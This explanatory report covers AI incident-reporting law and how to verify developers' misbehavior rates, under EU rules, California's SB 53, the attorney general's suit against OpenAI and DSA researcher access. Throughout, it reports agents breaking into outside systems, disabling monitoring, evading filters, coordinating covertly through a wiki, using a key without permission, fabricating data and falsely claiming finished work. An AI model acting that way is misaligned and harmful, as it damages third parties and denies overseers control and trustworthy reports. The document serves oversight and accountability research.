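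The Commission sometimes confirms that a report exists. Four security researchers found that agents identifying themselves as OpenAI systems had used DseWiki, a German site for software developers, as a message board. The researchers attributed 14,666 edits between May 11 and July 2, 2026, to 3,103 agents. A Commission spokesperson confirmed that OpenAI had filed an incident report but declined to give the date, according to ABC Color's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI tras el uso de una web* (2026). Without that date, outsiders could not check whether OpenAI had reported the edits on time, although they could study the edits in detail.

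According to TVN24's *OpenAI i Anthropic muszą złożyć wyjaśnienia. UE reaguje na incydenty z AI*, Commission officials confirmed that OpenAI and Anthropic had told them about the break-ins before disclosing the incidents publicly.

### Counts without a denominator

A single genuine report disproves a developer's claim that it had no serious incidents. The authorities could also compare the number of incidents a developer admits publicly with the number in its reports. But even all the reports together could not confirm a low misbehavior rate, because they omit most of the information needed to calculate one.

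For agents, the expected number of reported incidents, R, is

R = N · p · h · d

where N is the number of agent runs and p is the misbehavior rate. The share of misbehaving runs that cause serious harm is h, and d is the share of those harmful runs that the developer detects and reports. The Code does not require developers to disclose N, and outsiders rarely have good estimates of h or d.

Suppose a developer reports three incidents in a year and is known to have had 1 billion agent runs. The implied misbehavior rate still depends heavily on the other two values:

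| Misbehaving runs that cause serious harm | Harmful runs detected and reported | Implied misbehavior rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 50% | 6 per 100,000 runs |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 10% | 3,000 per 100,000 runs |

The same three reports are consistent with misbehavior rates that differ by a factor of 500. Even if the developer had reported nothing, misbehavior could occur in up to 3% of runs by the rule of three, assuming serious harm is as rare and reporting as poor as in the bottom row.

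Comparing developers by their incident counts can also be misleading. A company that monitors its agents closely will find and report more incidents than a careless competitor with the same misbehavior rate. The Code allows developers to combine similar incidents in one report, so there can be fewer reports than incidents.

The Commission could ask developers for the number of runs and calculate how many serious incidents they report per million runs. Both figures would have to cover the same region, since dividing incidents in Europe by runs worldwide would understate the rate. Even a correct rate would cover only reported serious harm and would leave out misbehavior that causes no serious harm.

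## Incident reporting in California and the dispute over OpenAI's incidents

California also requires AI developers to report serious incidents, but defines them much more narrowly than the EU does. In 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into another company's servers and an Australian government website, but neither event appears to have been reportable under California law. The state's attorney general instead obtained a count of such events through an investigation. He says OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times in testing.

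### What SB 53 requires

The Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect on January 1, 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) contains the full text. The Act applies to frontier developers, meaning those that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations, counting any later fine-tuning. Some duties apply only to large frontier developers, which had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

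Frontier developers must report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services. There are four kinds:

1. Someone gains unauthorized access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behavior), alters them or takes a copy, and this results in death or bodily injury.
2. A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm.
3. Loss of control of a model causes death or bodily injury.
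4. A model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit such behavior, and in a way that demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk".

The Act defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight; or evading the control of its developer or user. The Act does not define "loss of control".

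A developer has 15 days to report after it discovers a critical safety incident. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The 24-hour deadline applies only to events that already meet the definition of a critical safety incident. If an agent escaped and was about to shut down a hospital's ventilators, the escape would not meet that definition until someone was hurt, unless the agent had also deceived its developer to get around its controls.

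The report can be brief. It must give the date, a short description of the incident, the reasons it qualifies and whether it involved internal use of a model. The Act does not require developers to give the number of agent runs or analyze the root cause. It also gives the Office of Emergency Services no power to demand the logs behind a report, whereas the European Commission can demand documents from developers. Members of the public can also report incidents, but the Office is only required to review reports from developers.

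Large developers must also send the Office confidential summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models. The summaries are due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer chooses. They could be valuable because many of the incidents of 2026 happened inside the companies, but the developer writes both the assessment and the summary.

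SB 53 prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how a developer manages it. It also prohibits large developers from misleading anyone about whether they follow their own published safety frameworks. Reasonable statements made in good faith are exempt. A developer that lied about its safeguards against autonomous cyberattacks could therefore break the law. Understating how often its chatbot falsely claims to have finished a task would probably not be illegal, because that rate has little to do with catastrophic risk.

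Large developers that break these rules face penalties of up to $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can sue to recover them. The attorney general can also act if a large developer fails to follow its own framework.

Employees may know about incidents that their company has not reported. SB 53 protects employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with the authority to investigate. They need reasonable cause to believe that the company has violated the Act or that a catastrophic risk from its activities poses a specific and substantial danger to the public. Large developers must also provide an internal channel for anonymous reports. These protections do not cover disclosures to journalists or outside researchers.

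Incident reports, internal-use summaries and employees' reports are exempt from public-records requests. Beginning January 1, 2027, the Office must produce an annual report on the incidents it has reviewed, but with only anonymized and aggregated information, so a reader could not use it to check how many incidents a particular developer reported.

### How many publicized incidents qualify

The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, citing Politico, reports that the attack on Hugging Face fell outside SB 53's disclosure and enforcement rules. Similar breakouts at Anthropic and Meta did not trigger the law either.

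Readers can compare other publicized incidents with the definitions in the same way. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI and Anthropic are reportedly investigating tens of thousands of AI security* describes the Australian breach, a leak of ChatGPT users' images and a model that got past network filters during training. Martin's *OpenAI discloses six new AI misalignment incidents of 'rogue' behaviour* (2026) describes a model that wrote itself notes about hiding its errors. Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), a lawsuit by four advocacy groups, describes a false tip to the police. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that OpenAI discovered that agents it used internally could disable monitoring.

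| Incident | What happened | Critical safety incident? |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face attack | Hundreds of OpenAI agents attacked another company | Probably not: no known injury or catastrophic loss |
| Australian Medicare statistics portal | OpenAI agents accessed non-public files | Probably not, for the same reason |
| False police tip | An Anthropic model sent a false report to Philadelphia police | Probably not, for the same reason |
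| Leaked images | OpenAI agents posted 53 images from ChatGPT users online | Probably not, for the same reason |
| Hidden notes | GPT-5.6 Sol reminded itself to hide errors from users | Probably not: the known deception targeted users, not the developer |
| Network bypass | An OpenAI model evaded filters and contacted an outside chatbot | Unclear |
| Disabled monitoring | OpenAI's internal agents could suppress alerts and disable monitoring | Unclear |

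Five of the seven incidents probably fall outside the definitions. The network bypass is harder to classify because it happened during training, not in a test designed to elicit deception. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert within 15 minutes, but the automatic kill switch failed and the run continued for another two and a half hours. The model clearly got around a control, but it may not have deceived OpenAI to do so, and contacting a chatbot may not have demonstrated a materially increased catastrophic risk.

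Incidents in which agents switch off monitoring come closer to meeting the definition, but the same two questions would remain. The developer answers them first, and it files no report if it decides that an incident does not qualify.

SB 53 may also not cover some deaths that the EU's rules could require developers to report. If a chatbot encouraged a user to die by suicide, for example, the harmful conversation would not obviously count as a "loss of control". SB 53 also doesn't require developers to tell victims. OpenAI took 84 days to notify the Australian agency of the breach, and a report to California's Office of Emergency Services would not necessarily have reached the agency any sooner.

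### The attorney general's lawsuit

On November 16, 2026, California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI recently admitted losing control of its autonomous agents "over 80 times during testing". According to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026), this is more than OpenAI had disclosed publicly or outside researchers had found.

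Bonta accuses OpenAI of refusing to give detailed information about all the incidents it knows of. He says the company answered his subpoenas with publicly available information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications that described selected incidents only in general terms.

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the state appears to be singling out one company for a problem that every major AI lab has identified. He told the Associated Press that OpenAI had made an "extensive and transparent effort" to understand and address the behavior. As evidence, he cited its technical and independent reports, stronger safeguards and a new framework for identifying misaligned agents. He also said that OpenAI had engaged constructively with the attorney general and would continue to. In the statements that both outlets quote, he does not dispute the figure of 80.

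No court has ruled on any of the allegations, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. The figure of 80 counts cases that OpenAI reported to the state, not confirmed cyberattacks. Still, a company under investigation has little reason to exaggerate such a number, so 80 is a plausible minimum under whatever definition OpenAI used.

The true number of incidents could be higher. OpenAI told the state that it learned of the Hugging Face attack only when Hugging Face informed it. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports that METR has testified to Congress that many developers rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor models under test, or on prompts to restrain them. A count based on such monitoring would omit any incidents the monitors missed. Without the number of test runs, the count also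 cannot show how often OpenAI loses control of its models.

Bonta brought the case under two older laws, and the complaint's caption does not cite SB 53. The Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and public nuisance law prohibits conduct that harms a community or a considerable number of people. The state can use these laws to challenge incidents that SB 53 does not require developers to report. For example, it can challenge a misleading safety statement under the Unfair Competition Law even if the statement does not concern a catastrophic risk.

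One of the state's central allegations is that OpenAI assured the public that its experiments ran under strict control and constant oversight. The figure of 80 escapes is not enough to determine whether that was true. They could even be evidence of effective oversight if OpenAI had stopped them all within minutes, but the assurance would be hard to defend if its agents had spent weeks on outside websites without anyone responding. The state would need to know when each escape began, when an alert went off and when someone intervened, which logs could show.

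The state is asking for $2,500 per violation from each defendant, well below SB 53's maximum of $1 million. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each of the two named OpenAI entities, the penalties would total $400,000. A court could count violations differently, for example by treating each misleading statement as one. The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits it made through the alleged misconduct, which may cost the company more than the penalties, and it is seeking court orders that would change how OpenAI operates.

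If the case goes forward, the state can ask the court to order OpenAI to hand over more records. The advocacy groups' lawsuit, filed four days earlier against OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX, could let the groups seek records from all five companies in a similar way. But courts can keep trade secrets and security details confidential, so a judge and the opposing lawyers might see logs that the public never does.

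### From six incidents to tens of thousands

OpenAI began disclosing incidents more systematically after outsiders found one it had not disclosed. On September 4, researchers led by the Nightingale Collective published findings about the activity of OpenAI agents on DseWiki, a German site for software developers. The next day, OpenAI acknowledged that it had not made the episode public and promised a reporting framework, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026).

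The framework OpenAI published on September 16 is far broader than SB 53. It covers unauthorized actions, attempts to evade oversight and unapproved coordination between AI systems, from development through deployment, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency*. An incident can qualify even if it caused no harm and is not part of a wider pattern. OpenAI intends to publish reports before it has fully explained or fixed the behavior. TheWrap's *OpenAI Shares 6 'Concerning' Incidents Involving Its AI Models* reports that OpenAI conceded its earlier disclosures had been "ad hoc and less frequent than ideal".

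The first six reports describe these cases:

- GPT-5.6 Sol wrote itself notes to hide errors from users, and some of the notes told it to invent missing data.
- An unreleased model added instructions to its own notes, including one to disregard its constraints. OpenAI found 27 affected notes.
- A model found a programming key online and used it without permission. When it still could not find the figures it needed, it made them up.
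- An unreleased model solved a problem with code, then uploaded its own file to the internet so that it could cite a web source.
- Agents communicated through an internal software repository.
- In a separate case, agents communicated through a public file-sharing site.

OpenAI said that these cases do not indicate how often its models behave this way. Outsiders can still learn from them what kinds of failure to look for, and a researcher could design a test for some of these, such as whether a model fabricates a source when it cannot find one. But OpenAI decides what to investigate and publish, so the six reports cannot show that its other incidents were less serious.

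The count in Mills's article is much larger because it includes any step that outside evaluators would consider problematic. Her unnamed sources said the total could grow well beyond tens of thousands. They listed varied behavior, including models bypassing guardrails, hijacking websites and prompting themselves. Some of the incidents came from tests in which the companies were trying to make a model misbehave, and most are not known to have caused real-world harm.

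Large numbers of tests can produce such a total even when misbehavior is uncommon. Mills reports that Anthropic and other companies conduct hundreds of thousands of test runs, or more. If 4% of 500,000 runs included a problematic step, there would be 20,000 incidents. An invented example shows how one developer could reduce that count to 80, or to zero, without hiding anything:

| What counts as an incident | Number |
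|---|---|
| Any run with a problematic step | 20,000 |
| Only runs where the attempt succeeded (1 in 10) | 2,000 |
| Only those where testers were not trying to provoke it (1 in 5) | 400 |
| Related runs combined into one episode (5 runs each) | 80 |
| Only episodes that caused death or bodily injury | 0 |

Each number would be correct under its own definition. The real figures are even harder to compare, because all 80 come from OpenAI's testing, while Mills's total covers several organizations and includes real use. It is also unknown whether OpenAI combined related runs to reach its figure.

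The number of incidents in the DseWiki case depends on what is counted. OpenAI calls the whole episode the "wiki incident", while SiliconANGLE reports roughly 17,000 posts. The same events could therefore count as one incident, about 3,000 (one for each agent) or about 17,000 (one for each post).

Developers can also disagree with outsiders about whether an event was an incident. According to the magazine Mother Jones, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had interacted in unanticipated ways with US government websites, including two run by the Securities and Exchange Commission, but did not consider any of these interactions breaches. A count limited to breaches would leave them out, even though the agencies might have wanted to know about them.

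OpenAI could make its figure much easier to check by publishing a list of the 80 cases. For each, it could give the date, the number of agents and runs, whether testers were trying to provoke the behavior, whether it affected an outside system, and when OpenAI noticed it. Affected organizations could then compare the entries with their own server logs, and researchers could see which cases OpenAI had already disclosed.

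### Proposals to widen the law

In August 2026, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) describes the request as a break with the assumption that companies prefer fewer rules. According to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, OpenAI proposed that developers monitor models during training and evaluation for conduct that "could bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise that party.

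SB 53's 15-day deadline starts only when a developer discovers an incident, so a company that doesn't look for incidents may never have to report one. A duty to monitor would close this gap. OpenAI's wording would probably cover the attack on Hugging Face and the Australian breach, but probably not the hidden notes, because they involved no outside system.

OpenAI has reasons to support such a change besides public safety. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI* (2026) reports that the company has called the Hugging Face attack a "warning shot" and promised more isolated test environments. A legal duty would make OpenAI's competitors bear similar monitoring costs.

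The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a research institute, published a guide to implementing SB 53 on November 10. In *Trust but Verify* (2026), Scott Singer and colleagues describe the law as a way to gather evidence about AI risks before governments commit to stricter rules. The state trusts companies to design and disclose their safety practices, and public bodies are meant to verify their claims. Singer and colleagues consider this a critical first step but find that California still needs to improve its ability to evaluate models and ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. They also treat some basic questions as unsettled, including which companies the rules should cover, how detailed the safety frameworks should be and how officials should prioritize incident reports.

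The report's emphasis on verification fits the events of 2026, when the state had to use subpoenas to seek details that SB 53 did not provide. The report's contributors have close ties to both sides. Since working on it, one writer has joined the Office of Emergency Services, another has joined Anthropic, and a member of the advisory group has joined OpenAI.

New York has a similar law, the RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027. Singer and colleagues say SB 53 inspired the frameworks in New York and Illinois.

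On November 18, two days after the lawsuit, Governor Gavin Newsom released recommendations for changing California's approach. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) lists four main changes:

- The state, not the companies, would set baseline safety standards.
- Companies would undergo independent testing and verification throughout training, development and deployment.
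- The state would expand incident reporting and could order a company to shut down a model in an emergency.
- The state could cap the development and use of AI that designs its own successors without human input.

These are recommendations, so SB 53's existing definitions still apply. The announcement does not specify which additional incidents developers would have to report. If the state only removed the requirement that an incident result in death or bodily injury, it would learn about more break-ins, but it would still depend on developers to find and describe them. California has also passed laws on AI auditors, and independent verifiers could test those descriptions if they had access to logs.

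## Researcher access under the EU Digital Services Act and proposals for AI

Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires very large online platforms and search engines, those with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU, to share data with independent researchers who study the risks that these services pose to society. The law was written mainly for social networks, marketplaces and search engines. In August 2026, the European Commission extended its strictest rules, including Article 40, to ChatGPT, so researchers may eventually be able to check a misbehavior rate against real conversations.

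### Public and non-public data

Article 40(12) covers data that anyone can see on a service, such as public posts and their view counts. Researchers at universities and nonprofits apply to the company itself, which decides whether they qualify.

Article 40(4) covers non-public data, such as records of what a recommendation system showed to each user. The company must give this data to vetted researchers, whom a national regulator called a Digital Services Coordinator has approved for a particular project. These researchers must belong to a research organization, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and show that they can keep the data secure. *Post-Post-API Age* (Mimizuka, Brown and colleagues, 2025) points out that researchers outside the EU can also apply, but they too must study risks to the EU.

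The Act calls these systemic risks but does not define the term precisely. *The Great Data Standoff* (Goanta, Zannettou and colleagues, 2025) lists the examples the Act gives: illegal content and harm to fundamental rights, to elections and public security, and to public health or people's well-being. Researchers can also request data to assess whether a company's measures against such risks are adequate.

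### How a request for non-public data works

A delegated act, a more detailed law that the Commission adopted in July 2025, sets out the procedure for non-public data. It took effect that October, and within a week AlgorithmWatch, a nonprofit that investigates automated systems, filed one of the first requests. It wanted to know how many people still visit websites after a Google search and how many stay on Google to read its AI Overviews, the AI-written answers above the search results. A request like this goes through seven steps:

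1. **Finding the data.** The company publishes an overview of the data it holds, with examples of datasets that researchers could request.
2. **Application.** The researchers describe their question, the systemic risk, the data they need and how they will protect it. They can apply in their own country or in the one where the company has its EU base, which is Ireland for Google.
3. **Vetting.** Only the coordinator in the company's country can make the decision. It has 80 working days.
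4. **Reasoned request.** If the coordinator approves, it sends the company a formal request that specifies the data and the means of access.
5. **Objections.** The company has 15 days to ask for changes. It can argue that it does not have the data, or that sharing it would create serious security problems or expose confidential information such as trade secrets. It must propose an alternative, and the coordinator decides. The company can also ask for mediation.
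6. **Access.** For sensitive data, the coordinator can require the researchers to use a secure processing environment, a controlled computer system where they can analyze the data but not take it away.
7. **Publication.** The researchers must make their results available free of charge within a reasonable time.

Google could object only on narrow grounds. It could not refuse AlgorithmWatch's request because the answer might embarrass it, and it has no right to choose the researchers or rewrite their question. *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, September 2026) reports that AlgorithmWatch was already using vetted access for its investigation, but does not say what data Google supplied.

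### What researchers have run into

Researchers have to specify the data they want, but only the company knows everything it holds. Goanta and colleagues call this a standoff. They worked through the problem for Romania's 2024 presidential election, whose first round the Constitutional Court annulled over suspected manipulation on TikTok. To decide what a researcher should request, they studied the data that earlier election research had used and compared it with TikTok's documentation, data donated by users, and TikTok's programming interface for researchers.

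Researchers could prepare a request to a chatbot developer in the same way. A user's exported chat history shows part of what the developer stores about each conversation, and system cards describe some of the developer's internal measurements. For example, a researcher could ask by name for the labels from the deception monitor described in the GPT-5 system card. Data that a developer has never mentioned would be much harder to request.

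Most of the evidence on how companies treat researchers concerns public data, because the procedure for non-public data is new. Mimizuka and colleagues received 180 survey responses from researchers and interviewed 19 respondents or their colleagues, finishing the interviews in February 2025. Most respondents who had applied for data had been rejected or had not heard back. Interviewees complained of refusals without adequate reasons and of tools that were clumsy or lacked the data they needed. Researchers with bad experiences may have been more likely to volunteer for the survey, so it cannot provide a reliable refusal rate.

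Many researchers never applied for access. Fifteen respondents said they had not applied to X because its application process was problematic, and 12 said the same of Meta. For Google Search, the most common reason was not knowing they could ask.

In *The Accountability Paradox*, Burnat and Davidson (2026) compared the policies of 19 large services with eight parts of Article 40, using evidence up to the end of 2024. They found that companies restricted researchers while continuing to give commercial partners extensive access. X, for example, closed its academic program in 2023 and sent researchers to paid plans that cost up to $5,000 a month. The services' low scores for access to non-public data are less informative, because the delegated act did not yet exist.

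Goanta and colleagues warn that requests under the new procedure could overwhelm the coordinators in Ireland and the Netherlands, where most of the largest companies have their EU base. In *Research Opportunities and Challenges of the EU's Digital Services Act* (2025), Pierri, Araujo and colleagues, who took part in a pilot program for the procedure, expected its first decisions in late February 2026. They write that researchers need a grant to pay for the months of work that a data request takes, but need data to win the grant.

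Some companies told Pierri and colleagues that they would prefer to test researchers' hypotheses themselves. Meta's collaboration with about two dozen outside researchers on a study of the 2020 US election shows the danger of this. According to a later independent analysis, the study made Meta's platforms look better at curbing misinformation than they normally were, because it did not reveal that Meta had temporarily changed its algorithms around the election. An AI developer could likewise tighten its safeguards during the weeks under study, so a request should ask for a record of all such changes.

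Researchers can also receive incomplete data without knowing it. Mimizuka and colleagues recount that in an earlier project, Social Science One, Facebook gave researchers a dataset that turned out to be missing half its contents because of production errors. A legal right to data does not guarantee that a company will hand over all of it, even if the company does not intend to mislead.

### Enforcement

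In December 2025, the Commission fined X €120 million in its first decision that a company had broken the DSA. One of the three violations was X's failure to give researchers access to public data. The Commission objected that X's terms banned eligible researchers from collecting public data automatically, and that its application process created unnecessary barriers. The other violations concerned X's blue checkmarks and its archive of advertisements.

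The decision confirms that the Commission will treat obstruction of researchers as a violation, but it does not test the procedure for non-public data. It also came two years after the Commission opened the case. If a researcher needed a similar decision to obtain chat logs, the developer might have deleted many of them by then.

Fines can reach 6% of a company's worldwide annual revenue. By the end of August 2026, the Commission's fines under the Act totaled €870 million, including €550 million against the shopping site AliExpress, according to Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Is Now A "Very Large Online Search Engine" In The EU*. These totals cover every kind of violation, so they are weak evidence of how strictly the Commission will enforce access to data.

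### Whether the Act covers chatbots

On August 31, 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT under the Act, the first chatbot to be designated. The Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act* gives OpenAI until January 2027 to meet the additional obligations. If a researcher applied at the start of January and the Irish coordinator used its full 80 working days, the decision would come in late April or early May. Any objections from OpenAI would add several weeks.

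The Commission classed ChatGPT as a very large online search engine. The Act defines a search engine as a service that lets users search "in principle, all websites". According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, the Commission reasoned that ChatGPT qualifies because it can answer prompts by searching the web. The Commission based the designation on OpenAI's count of about 159.1 million average monthly users of ChatGPT search in the EU.

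It is less clear whether the designation covers ordinary chats, in which ChatGPT answers without searching. Vermeulen and Lemoine say that the decision does not appear to separate ChatGPT's functions. They compare it with Snapchat's designation, which covers the social network but not private messaging. However, OpenAI must also assess risks from systems related to its search engine, and Vermeulen and Lemoine see a case that the chat function is such a system. Business Standard's *EU classifies ChatGPT as 'Very Large Online Search Engine' under DSA* reports that the Commission will be able to investigate the functions behind ChatGPT and related systems "where applicable", which does not settle whether ordinary chats are covered.

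Nothing in Article 40(4) limits requests to posts that a user made public, so the privacy of a chat does not by itself rule it out. A vetted researcher's chances probably depend on which product the data comes from:

| Data | Could a vetted researcher request it? |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT conversations that used web search | Probably |
| Other ChatGPT conversations | Arguable: chat would have to count as a related system |
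| Agent runs started within ChatGPT | Unclear, with a better case if the agent searches the web |
| Logs from Codex or business use of the API | Probably not: these are separate from the search service |
| Google's AI Overviews | Yes: they are part of Google Search |
| Grok's replies on X | Probably: Grok is built into a designated platform |
| Claude conversations | No, unless the Commission also designates Claude |

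These are interpretations of the Act, not rulings. The Grok entry is based on the Commission's statement, reported by Agence Europe, that the Act could cover large AI models if they were built into an already designated service. The potentially most damaging misbehavior is often recorded in the logs that the Act is least likely to cover. For instance, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal test, not while answering a ChatGPT user.

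Public-data access would be of little help in checking misbehavior rates. It would give researchers whatever is publicly accessible on ChatGPT's interface, which could include conversations that users shared through a public link. But people share conversations because they find them funny, useful or alarming, so researchers cannot use shared conversations to estimate how common a behavior is.

Researchers would also have to connect the misbehavior to a systemic risk. This is fairly easy for replies that encourage self-harm, because the Act names mental well-being. It is harder when a model falsely claims to have finished a task, though researchers could argue that such claims harm consumers on a large scale, since the Act counts consumer protection among the fundamental rights at stake. Researchers would have a better argument if OpenAI cited its falling deception rate as evidence that it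 had reduced a systemic risk, because they could then ask for the data needed to assess that measure.

### Proposals for access to AI usage data

Several groups have proposed access designed for AI companies from the start. The most detailed plan comes from the AI Disclosures Project at the Social Science Research Council, a US nonprofit. Strauss and colleagues, who work there, want developers to open a secure interface for high-risk applications, with three streams of data:

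- event logs that summarize activity, with random noise added to protect individual users
- traces, which record the inputs, outputs and steps of a system in detail, including when a safeguard intervened
- a record of each model's version, training and known limitations

Under the plan in the AI Disclosures Project's *We analyzed over 9,000 Generative AI Papers…* (2025), access would depend on who was asking. Academics with verified identities and affiliations could see a limited number of samples. Accredited auditors could get deeper access after signing confidentiality agreements, and regulators could demand whatever they needed. The paper describes the plan as a first pass and asks for suggestions.

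The traces matter most for checking misbehavior rates. Researchers can use an event log to count the replies that the developer's monitor flagged, but they need the underlying text to judge whether the flags were right. The limit on academic samples would therefore be crucial. If misbehavior occurs in 35 of every 100,000 replies, a random sample of 10,000 would contain three or four cases, too few to confirm or refute the developer's figure. Academics would need either a higher limit or the right to choose which groups of replies to sample more heavily.

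The developer would still operate the interface and decide what entered the logs. Strauss and colleagues propose safe harbors to encourage cooperation, which would shield companies from liability for what they share and researchers from liability for studying it. They compare this to US law on banks, which must report suspicious transactions and are protected from lawsuits for doing so in good faith. The comparison fits the liability protection but not openness, because banks may not reveal even that a report exists.

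Nicholas (2024) is more cautious in *Grounding AI Policy*, an earlier report for the Center for Democracy & Technology, a US civil-liberties group. He recommends that companies make it easier for users to donate their chats, publish statistics on use in sensitive areas such as health care, and pilot direct access for researchers. He doubts that technical protections can reduce the privacy risks of direct access enough to justify it. He also asks lawmakers to let companies test privacy-preserving methods without legal repercussions and to protect researchers who build tools for collecting donated chats.

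### Anthropic's pilot program

In spring 2026, Anthropic let three outside groups, METR and research labs at Stanford and Oxford, study how people use Claude. Anthropic believes this was the first arrangement of its kind. Each group wrote questions about a sample of roughly 250,000 conversations. Claude answered the questions for every conversation, and the researchers saw only the resulting categories and the percentage of conversations in each.

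The groups could publish findings that were inconvenient for Anthropic, but the company kept the right to review their work for user privacy, its own confidential information, material that could help people break its rules, and accuracy. Anthropic says it had no other say over the findings, though an accuracy review could give a developer a way to delay an unwelcome result. Anthropic also chose the participants, paid for the analysis, reviewed every category before releasing it, and left out all business and API customers.

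A researcher could use such a program to estimate how often Claude claimed to have finished work that it had not done. But Claude would be grading its own conduct, and outsiders could not read the conversations to check the grades. Anthropic acknowledges that a badly worded question can produce misleading categories and that such errors are hard to catch. The groups first tested their questions on WildChat, where they could read the text, but some questions that worked there gave misleading results on Claude's traffic. Anthropic removed one of Oxford's questions for this reason, according to *Inside 750,000 Claude Conversations*, an article by the privacy-software vendor Captain Compliance.

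A method from METR's study could partly solve this problem. METR asked Claude to estimate how long coding tasks would have taken without AI, then compared the estimates with known completion times from an earlier study of developers. A researcher checking a misbehavior rate could similarly have the grader label conversations whose correct labels are already known. This would measure the grader's errors on those conversations, but it might make different errors on private ones.

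### Objections and replies

Privacy is a more serious problem for chats than for most social-media data, because people write posts for others to read but often confide in a chatbot. Aggregate results carry much less risk than the conversations themselves. Before Anthropic published the pilot's data, researchers at Imperial College London spent two weeks trying to identify users from it and failed, Captain Compliance reports. They did link one category to a well-known open-source project by its distinctive wording. The test supports publishing aggregate results, but it does not show that researchers can safely read raw conversations. Protecting users in that case requires limiting how many conversations researchers read, preventing them from copying the text, and leaving out subjects the study does not need.

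Companies also worry that a competitor could use their logs to train an imitation, but a few thousand replies that cannot leave a secure environment would be of little use for that. Confidential prompts from business customers are harder to deal with. Researchers could leave them out, but the resulting rate would not cover business use. As one compromise, researchers could receive the grader's labels for business traffic and read the text only where a customer agreed.

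There is disagreement about how much effort sharing data would take. Strauss and colleagues argue that it would take little, because companies already record traces in standard formats. Anthropic found its own pilot for sharing usage data slow and resource-intensive, even though the researchers never received raw text. The difference is probably due to review, since exporting a log can be automatic, but Anthropic had people check every category before release. Pierri and colleagues recommend sorting datasets by sensitivity and using standard agreements for each level, which would at least spare each new project from negotiating from scratch.

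Another concern is that the data could be misused. After the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica exploited Facebook users' data to target voters, Facebook sharply restricted access for researchers too. Chat logs can also contain methods for getting around a model's safeguards. Anthropic withheld or altered the categories that described such methods and told the researchers why. These changes affected less than 5% of the categories and conversations in each study, so the same precaution need not prevent most research. However, a study of successful attacks on the safeguards would lose the data it needed, so vetted researchers would need access to data that the public could not see.

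Finally, the DSA supports only research on risks in the EU, while developers usually report worldwide rates. Researchers with a European sample can still detect an unreliable grader by comparing its labels with the text, but they cannot confirm the worldwide rate, because people elsewhere may use the model for other tasks and in other languages. If developers published a separate rate for the EU, researchers could compare it with their sample.

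### Checking a rate of false claims about finished work

Suppose that OpenAI reports that ChatGPT falsely claimed to have finished a task in 40 of every 100,000 replies to EU users. It based this invented figure on a random sample of 1 million replies, of which its grader flagged 400. A vetted researcher who wanted to check the figure would need:

- the sampling plan, with the dates, the exclusions and the rule for choosing replies
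- the grader's instructions, the name of the grading model and its label for each of the 1 million replies
- the version of the model that wrote each reply
- a stratified sample of replies to read in a secure environment, drawn more heavily from the suspicious ones
- the conversation leading up to each of these replies, with the tool calls and their results

The tool results are essential because "I've saved the file" looks the same whether or not the model saved it. A second grader could use them to find suspicious replies that the first one missed, such as claims of success that followed an error message. The researcher might then find the following:

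| Group | Replies | Read by the researcher | False claims found | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged by OpenAI's grader | 400 | 400 | 300 | 300 |
| Not flagged, but suspicious | 20,000 | 2,000 | 20 | 200 |
| Not flagged and not suspicious | 979,600 | 2,000 | 0 | 0 |

A quarter of OpenAI's flags were wrong, but its grader also missed about 200 real cases, so the estimated rate is 50 per 100,000, higher than the 40 that OpenAI reported. Because the researcher found only 20 cases in the suspicious group, the range from sampling error alone is about 42 to 61.

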